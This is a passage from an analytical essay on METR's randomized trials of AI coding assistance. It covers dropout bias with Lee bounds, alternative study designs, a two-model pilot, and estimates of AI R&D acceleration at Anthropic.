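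The exit interviews could have provided some information about dropped issues. The interviewers' outline included a question about issues that developers gave up on because they were harder than expected, but the interviewers did not ask everyone every question. Some interviews also took place about six weeks after the developer's last issue, so the developer may have forgotten details.

METR staff also read the dropped issues and concluded that the reasons for dropping them were unrelated to the condition. A project's public record can show that someone else fixed a bug or that a feature became irrelevant, which would cover eight of the 24, but it can't show whether a developer would have finished a hard issue under the other condition.

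### A clue from the coin flips

The number of issues in each condition offers a hint about the missing split. The completed issues split somewhat unevenly, and adding the 13 undone ones gives 142 and 117, which is still uneven. The 24 deliberate drops could change the totals more, assuming that METR had already assigned them:

- If all 24 were AI-disallowed, METR assigned 142 AI-allowed and 141 AI-disallowed issues.
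- If 12 came from each condition, it assigned 154 and 129.
- If all 24 were AI-allowed, it assigned 166 and 117.

A fair coin is about three times as likely to give 142 and 141 as 154 and 129. It would give a split as uneven as 166 and 117 less than 1% of the time. The totals are therefore weak evidence that developers dropped more AI-disallowed issues than AI-allowed ones. Chance often produces uneven splits, and the developers' own explanations suggest otherwise.

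The question can't be answered from METR's published data as Reinhart describes it, because the data contains the 246 completed tasks and has no column for dropped ones. METR could answer it by publishing how many of the 24 dropped issues were AI-disallowed.

### How far could dropout move the result?

Without the split, researchers can still calculate how much dropout could have biased the result, using a method the economist David Lee developed in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009). Lee studied Job Corps, a US program that offers disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 several months of residential education and job training. An evaluation had randomly barred some applicants from the program for three years. Researchers can observe a wage only for someone who has a job, and the program affected who had one. Employed people in the two groups might therefore have differed in ways unrelated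 to their training, just as finished issues may differ between METR's two conditions.

Lee calculates how many extra people have an observed wage in one group and trims that number from the group. Trimming the highest wages gives one limit on the program's effect, and trimming the lowest gives the other. Applied to METR's trial without the 24 deliberate drops, the method works as follows:

1. Developers finished 95.8% of AI-allowed issues and 94.0% of AI-disallowed ones.
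2. The share of finished AI-allowed issues to trim is 1 − 0.940 ÷ 0.958, or about 1.8%. This is two or three issues out of 136.
3. To get the lowest possible S, assume that developers would have abandoned these issues without AI and that they were the ones that overran their forecasts most. Remove them.
4. To get the highest possible S, remove the issues that took the least time relative to their forecasts instead.

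METR's summary figures are enough for a rough answer. If the regression errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, trimming a share *p* from one end moves the average log time by

*s* × φ(*z*) ÷ (1 − *p*),

where *z* is the cutoff that leaves a share *p* in the tail of a standard normal distribution, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. With *s* at about 0.62 and *p* at 1.8%, the shift is about 0.028. METR's estimate of b is 0.174, so b lies between 0.146 and 0.202, and S lies between +16% and +22%.

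The size of the trim depends on the difference between the two completion rates, not on how much data is missing overall. In the Job Corps data, Lee bounded the effect on wages 90 weeks after assignment between 4.2% and 4.3%, although about 54% of people had no observed wage.

This precision depends on assignment affecting completion in only one direction, which *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes*, an earlier version of Lee's article, calls the key assumption. For METR's trial, this means that allowing AI can lead a developer to finish an issue they would otherwise abandon, but never to abandon one they would otherwise finish. The assumption could easily fail, because AI may help a developer through one hard issue and waste so much time on another that the developer gives up. If these cases balanced out, the completion rates would be equal and the method would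 trim nothing, even though the finished issues differed between conditions.

The lecture notes *Partial Identification* suggest that the assumption is probably wrong if completion rates are equal but the finished issues differ between conditions in characteristics that predict completion. METR could check for this by comparing the forecasts and types of the finished issues in each condition. The AI-allowed issues had longer forecasts on average, but chance could explain that difference.

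Without the assumption, the two conditions may have lost entirely different kinds of issues. Both groups then need trimming, at opposite ends, which makes the range much wider. The table gives both ranges for several possible splits of the 24 deliberately dropped issues.

| Dropped issues included | Assigned issues (AI-allowed / AI-disallowed) | S if assignment pushes completion in one direction | S without that assumption |
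|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 / 117 | +16% to +22% | +3% to +37% |
| 12 from each condition | 154 / 129 | +13% to +25% | −16% to +68% |
| All 24 AI-disallowed | 142 / 141 | −3% to +46% | −13% to +63% |
| All 24 AI-allowed | 166 / 117 | +2% to +38% | −12% to +61% |

If all 24 were AI-disallowed, developers finished only 78% of the AI-disallowed issues, and the method trims about 18.5% of the finished AI-allowed ones, or 25 issues. The range then barely includes zero. Under the one-direction assumption, dropout could explain the entire slowdown only if at least 22 of the 24 were AI-disallowed and the issues that developers finished only because they had AI were also the ones that overran most. Such a perfect match is implausible, though some tendency in this direction is plausible because people do abandon issues that drag on.

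The ranges without the assumption include even worse cases, which would arise only if each condition lost a different set of issues and those issues were extreme in opposite directions. The completion counts alone can't rule out a large bias, but that doesn't make one likely.

None of these ranges accounts for sampling error. Adding METR's sampling error to the narrowest range, +16% to +22%, widens it to roughly −1% to +43%. Losing even a few issues could therefore affect whether the result excludes zero.

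The ranges also cover only issues that developers would finish in either condition. If a developer can finish an issue only with AI, the issue has no completion time without AI, so S can't measure the benefit. A trial could report completion rates next to S to show whether AI makes more work possible.

### Finished issues that nobody reviewed

Another 27 issues had a finished pull request but no completed review when the early-2025 trial ended. Becker and colleagues kept them by filling in the average time after review for each issue's condition. Excluding them would have raised the number of missing issues from 37 to 64.

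Filling in an average assumes that the unreviewed changes would have needed about as much revision as the reviewed ones. This could be wrong if reviewers put off the most difficult changes. But the 27 issues were balanced between the conditions and had similar forecasts, so such delays would probably have affected both groups. The two averages differ by six minutes, but METR filled them in for only about a ninth of the issues, so this adds less than a minute to the difference in mean times.

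Becker and colleagues then tried two extreme alternatives, adding a full hour of revision to the unreviewed issues in one condition and none to those in the other. They report a slowdown of 14% when the hour is added to AI-allowed issues and 23% when it is added to the others. Adding time to AI-allowed issues can only increase the slowdown, so the two figures are presumably swapped.

An hour is several times the average revision time in either condition, so the true error is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. Both estimates still show a slowdown, but the +14% estimate is less certain. With the same standard error as the main estimate, its interval would run from about −2% to +33%.

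### Unequal completion in late 2025

In the late-2025 trial, dropout became more clearly related to whether AI was allowed. METR reports that some developers were less likely to complete AI-disallowed issues, and that one developer completed none of theirs. It considers this less serious than developers and issues never entering the trial, but does not give completion rates.

How much this matters depends on why developers left the issues undone. In the earlier example, a developer has 100 issues, all equally long without AI. The true S is −28%, but withholding the 30 issues that AI helps most gives −10%. If this developer instead submits all 100 but abandons any of the 30 that are assigned to AI-disallowed, the trial gives the correct −28%. The AI-allowed average is still 28% below the time needed without AI, and the AI-disallowed average doesn't change because the missing issues would have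 taken the same time as the rest.

Dropping an issue because AI would have made it much faster does not bias the results if the issue would take about as long without AI as others with the same forecast. Bias arises when the dropped issues would have taken longer than their forecasts suggested. A developer who refuses to start AI-disallowed issues probably causes less bias than one who starts every issue and gives up on those that prove difficult.

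To see how large the bias could be, suppose developers completed 95% of AI-allowed issues and 85% of AI-disallowed ones, and the regression errors were as large as in the first trial. Lee's method would trim about 10.5% of the finished AI-allowed issues. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, but S could then lie anywhere from −17% to +7%. If developers mostly abandoned issues that were taking a long time, the true S would be in the lower part of this range, which would support METR's view that its trial understates the speedup.

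One developer completed no AI-disallowed issues, so this developer's AI-allowed times can be compared only with other people's times. If the developer tends to overrun forecasts more than others do, AI will look slower than it is. But one person has little influence on the result of a trial with more than 800 tasks. Suppose this developer completed seven of about 400 AI-allowed issues and took 50% longer than others would, relative to the forecasts. That would raise S by less than one percentage point. A regression with a separate baseline for each developer would remove even this error, because someone who worked in only one condition would no longer affect the estimate.

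TFD points out that nobody can truly correct for missing observations without data on them. That data may not exist for issues that never entered the trial, but it is easier to get for dropout because METR has a list of every issue it assigned.

### Recording every assigned issue

A complete record would list the condition, forecasts and outcome for every assigned issue, including those that developers never started. Readers could then calculate the completion rates and replace the table of possible splits with a single row. They could also check whether the missing AI-disallowed issues had unusually long forecasts.

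Recording the time spent before giving up would help even more, because the issue would have taken at least that long to finish. In the example where AI has no effect and developers abandon ten long AI-disallowed issues, suppose they work for 150 minutes on each before giving up. Counting those 150 minutes as the completion time raises the AI-disallowed average from 100 to 105 minutes and lowers the false slowdown from 20% to 14%. Some bias remains because the issues would have taken 300 minutes to finish.

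Comparing medians removes the bias in this example. The median issue takes 100 minutes in both conditions, and the abandoned issues had already taken 150 minutes, so they belong in the upper half however long they would eventually have taken. But the median can't show whether AI changes the time spent on the longest issues, which account for a large share of a developer's hours.

Survival analysis can use such minimum times, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The standard methods assume that people who stop early are otherwise like those who continue. That assumption is doubtful here, since developers are most likely to give up on an issue when they expect it to take much longer. Researchers could get some idea of how wrong the assumption is by asking developers to estimate the remaining work when they abandon an issue.

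Developers should also note why they dropped an issue when they drop it, instead of recalling the reason weeks later in an interview. "Too hard" could mean that the developer couldn't find the cause of a bug, or that the fix was clear but too tedious to write by hand. AI might have changed the outcome in either case, but only the first suggests that the issue would have badly overrun its forecast.

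## Which other designs would avoid these biases, and at what cost?

By February 2026, METR had concluded that its issue-level trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR listed six other approaches: shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, randomizing developers, observational data, questionnaires and automated evaluations. None of them removes every bias. To run a trial that compares AI with no AI, researchers still have to persuade people to work without it. Without such a trial, they have to base the comparison on less reliable evidence, such as a developer's guess or an earlier trend.

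### Paying more for a shorter trial

A developer who won't give up AI on half of their work for several months might do so for a week at a higher rate. METR expects shorter, better-paid trials to improve compliance and so reduce selection. The cost is manageable. Developers spent about 490 hours on the issues in the early-2025 trial, which would cost roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour and $147,000 at twice that rate.

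However, a short trial makes it easier for developers to withhold an issue. A developer who wants to use AI on a 20-hour feature can simply leave it until the following week, whereas in a long trial the project's users might have to wait months for it. Paying a fixed fee for the week would avoid rewarding slow work, but it would give developers a reason to hurry or to list less work. In February, METR described the intensive trial only as a possibility.

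### Randomizing developers

METR could instead have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Work on an AI issue then couldn't affect the same developer's work on a no-AI issue, and developers with AI could run as many agents at once as they like. METR also expects that developers would withhold fewer individual issues under this design.

Randomizing developers instead of issues works best if researchers count everything a developer does during the trial. If developers still submit a list of issues and commit to finishing it, a 20-hour issue has the same 50% chance of having to be done without AI, so they have the same reason to leave it out. Even when all work counts, developers without AI can postpone the issue until the trial ends, while those with AI do it immediately. The two groups would then do different work, which is worse than both leaving the issue out.

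More developers would also refuse to take part, because joining would mean risking a whole trial without AI. Their refusals would worsen the bias from missing the developers who expect the most from AI. The trial would need many more developers to reach the same precision.

### Giving everyone the same task

If researchers set a fixed task, developers can't withhold or expand issues, and researchers can score every result the same way. Peng and colleagues used this design for their toy web server, and it leaves out maintainers' knowledge of their own projects. Participants also gain nothing from the finished work, so pay has to cover the full value of their time.

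Engineers' dependence on AI creates another difficulty. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most engineers now rely on AI so heavily that they are slower without it than engineers were before these tools existed. In its example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. If someone using AI finishes in five hours, S is −38% compared with the engineer of 2024, but −75% compared with today's engineer working without AI. The second figure measures the effect of losing the tools tomorrow and overstates how much they have added since 2024.

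Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes estimating how long a task would take without AI and measuring only the time with it. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. The design is cheap, but any error in the estimated time causes a proportional error in the speedup. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours without AI, the reported speedup would be twice the true one.

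Comparing two models on the same tasks would avoid that error. If times varied as much as in the early-2025 trial after adjustment for forecasts, the standard error with 50 tasks per model would be

0.62 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.12

on the log scale. The test could then detect that one model made people about 1.3 times as fast as the other, but would usually miss an improvement of 1.1 times.

### METR's pilot with two models

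METR tried this kind of comparison in the pilot it published on November 30, 2026. It randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Such a script trains an existing AI model further on new data, and its running time is a natural score.

Each participant had eight hours of active human time. METR found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4). This corresponds to S = −45% relative to working with Opus 4.6. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main research.

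Under this design, no developer has to work without AI, so those who refused to join the late-2025 trial have less reason to stay away. METR supplies the work, so developers can't keep the most suitable tasks out of the trial. The fixed time budget also reduces the problem of abandoned issues, because someone who makes little progress in eight hours still gets a score.

The 1.8 is easy to misread, however, because it compares the time needed to reach one level of performance. Suppose, as an illustration, that the script initially takes 60 minutes to run:

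| Human time spent | Running time with older model (minutes) | Running time with newer model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 33 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 25 |
| 4.4 hours | 29 | 24 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 22 |

People with the newer model cut their script's run time to 30 minutes 1.3 times as fast as people with the older model, and to 24 minutes about 1.8 times as fast. After eight hours, their script takes 8% less time to run. When progress slows toward the end, a small difference in run time can correspond to many hours of work, so a full comparison would show performance throughout the eight hours.

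If an agent can keep testing ideas while the participant is away, counting only human time favors models that work well alone, because that work doesn't count toward the eight-hour limit. This is reasonable when human attention is scarce, but the result is less relevant to someone who needs the faster script by the evening or has to pay for the computing power.

### From an older model to no AI

A comparison between two models can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The missing step is a multiplication:

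speedup from Fable 5 = speedup from Opus 4.6 × 1.8,

where both speedups are relative to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools in METR's first trial did, taking 19% longer, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast. The pilot is compatible with either.

METR could measure the speedup from an older model once, then compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the results. But the errors would accumulate. If each comparison had a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale, the product of four would have a standard error of 0.15 × √4 = 0.3, and its 95% interval would extend by a factor of 1.8 in each direction, which is as large as the improvement METR measured in the pilot. Multiplying is also valid only if the comparisons use similar people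 and tasks, so METR could not simply multiply a speedup measured on maintainers' own issues by one measured on a fine-tuning script.

Optimizing one script is a narrow test, even within AI research. Adding participants would make the 1.8 estimate less noisy but would not show whether the newer model helps as much with choosing an experiment or interpreting its results. A programmer optimizing a script can test each change immediately, which suits agents well, but much research has no such quick way to score progress.

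METR could combine the two designs by letting developers submit their own issues and randomly assigning an older or newer model to each issue. Developers would have less reason to withhold work, though some might still hold back issues for which they particularly wanted the newer model. The comparison would again use real work, but the problems of timing and scope would return. METR's pilot did not test this combination.

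### Asking people or examining their records

Questionnaires can cover people who would never join a trial and work they wouldn't submit to one. For its May 2026 survey, METR questioned 349 technical workers. Their estimates of AI's effect on their work could be far off, as the developers' were in early 2025, so METR also asked what payment they would accept to give up AI tools and how much they spent on them. A high figure in either answer shows that a worker values AI, but perhaps because it makes work pleasant rather than fast.

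Small surveys can be too weak to support even a broad conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed options. These changes would reduce noise but not a shared tendency to overestimate AI's benefit.

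Observational data record how people work when researchers don't intervene. METR's examples range from transcripts of individual sessions to an estimate that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. Such data can include work done with several agents running in parallel and work that developers would have withheld from a trial. However, they don't show what the same people would have done without AI. Developers who adopt agents early may already have been more productive, and work may change for other reasons at the same time.

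METR has tried several versions. Besides the transcript analysis of its own staff, METR's *Notes* examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and classify human and agent contributions to NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Public records are easier for outsiders to check than a company's internal data, but they cover only a small part of research.

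### Testing the AI alone

Automated evaluations avoid recruitment, pay and human timekeeping because the model does the task itself. In September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, to help judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.

A model's benchmark score can't be converted directly into a developer's speedup. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of issues, perhaps only 30% of its changes are ready to use. The rest may still save time if a developer can repair them quickly, or waste it if the developer spends an hour finding the fault.

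Testing the AI alone doesn't entirely remove the need for people who can work without it, because evaluations that compare models with people still need human completion times. The loss of practice described in *cyborg evals* would make people take longer on new tasks, so a model's time horizon would look longer than if it were measured against engineers from 2024.

### How METR studied research at Anthropic

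METR's largest attempt to measure acceleration without a condition that disallowed AI took place at Anthropic from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's data included unreleased models, although the team did not have unrestricted access to them.

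Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the main comparison, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

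This calculation assumes that progress would have continued at the old rate if AI had not begun to help more. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but better training methods or more staff could also speed up progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without that extra help would have been 1.2 times the old one, so the extra help made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI caused only half of the increase, the factor is about 1.3. Staff also used AI before October 2025, so neither figure measures the full effect of AI.

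The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it adopted the same change in training later. If so, coding agents need not have caused the acceleration. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so the two disagree mainly about how much of the later acceleration those factors explain.

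Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion can also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change in speed, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A randomized trial has its own selection problems, but readers can repeat the calculation if researchers publish the times.

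METR's shorter reviews before model releases relied even more on information from the company. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic, and added a few tests of its own. These reviews depend on the assumptions that the supplied information is representative and that success on the tests carries over to research. This uncertainty also affects decisions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

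### Inferring a speedup from code output

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this how much more research each person produced. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

In the simplest version, code output rises by a factor M, other work stays the same, and researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI. Research output then rises by

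U = M^β.

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is √8, or about 2.8. The exponent β reflects that code is only one part of research, so eight times as much code produces much less than eight times as much research. Kwa finds that U changes little if code can replace other work more or less easily than this version assumes. It changes more if researchers spent less time coding to begin with, falling to about 1.9 with β at 0.3.

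The formula also assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Using data from the early-2025 trial, Kwa calculates that, among ten developers who worked in both conditions, AI-allowed issues contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines as AI-disallowed issues (95% interval). If AI made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same function, real output rose 4.4-fold (8 ÷ 1.83), and U falls to about 2.1. Researchers may also write code that is fun to make but barely useful, which would reduce U further.

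A laboratory's overall progress may not speed up by as much as each researcher's U, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a factor of 2.8 becomes about 1.8. This is close to METR's estimate from benchmark scores, but both calculations depend on untested assumptions, so their agreement is only modest support for either result.

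### Repairing the issue-level trial

Researchers can reduce some of the biases and still assign real issues at random. METR's list of alternatives does not include the changes below, although METR's trials already used parts of some of them.

| Change | Main bias it addresses | What METR has tried |
|---|---|---|
| Log every candidate issue before assignment | Withheld issues | Both trials logged submitted issues in advance; logging withheld ones is a proposal |
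| Reveal one condition at a time | Choosing the order by condition | The early-2025 trial revealed conditions in batches |
| Record elapsed and active time | Unclear timing with agents | The early-2025 trial had self-reported times and some screen recordings |
| Follow up abandoned issues | Unequal dropout | METR asked developers for reasons; recording time already spent is a proposal |
| Make AI-disallowed assignments rarer | Refusal and withholding | A proposal |

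A log that includes withheld issues, checked against developers' public pull requests, would show roughly how much work is missing from the trial. But the log would take time to maintain, and developers might resent forecasting work they never intended to submit to the trial.

If METR revealed each condition only when the developer was ready to start, nobody could save AI-disallowed issues for the morning. The developer would have to begin immediately, because otherwise they could put off an unwelcome assignment until the next day. Agents make this harder, because a developer waiting for one may want to start another issue. Forbidding that would keep the time spent on each issue separate but remove the benefit of parallel work. METR could instead randomize whole days, much as Shearer did with tree planters, and let developers run any number of agents on AI days. Developers might then save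 work that suits AI for those days, and an issue begun on one day could carry over into the next.

Recording both elapsed and active time would let readers see whether a result depends on how developers count time spent waiting for an agent. Dividing time between overlapping issues would also require a record of when each agent was running and which issue the developer was working on. Software could log much of this automatically, but this would somewhat reduce developers' privacy.

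Besides recording the time already spent on abandoned issues, METR could pay the developer or a colleague to finish a random sample of them under the original condition. A colleague would know the code less well, so METR would need to analyze those times separately. Even a few completed cases would help show whether the abandoned issues were unusually long.

Making AI-disallowed assignments rarer would reduce what developers risk by submitting an issue. In the earlier illustration with pay of $50 an hour, the developer gains $100 if AI is allowed on the long issue and loses $800 if it isn't. A fair coin gives an average loss of $350. With a 10% chance of AI-disallowed, the average becomes

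0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $800 = +$10,

so submitting the issue is just worthwhile. The cost is precision. If times vary equally in both conditions, a 90–10 split needs about 2.8 times as many issues as an even split. The late-2025 trial's 800 tasks would have been about as informative as 290 divided evenly, but they might have included more of the work on which AI helps most.
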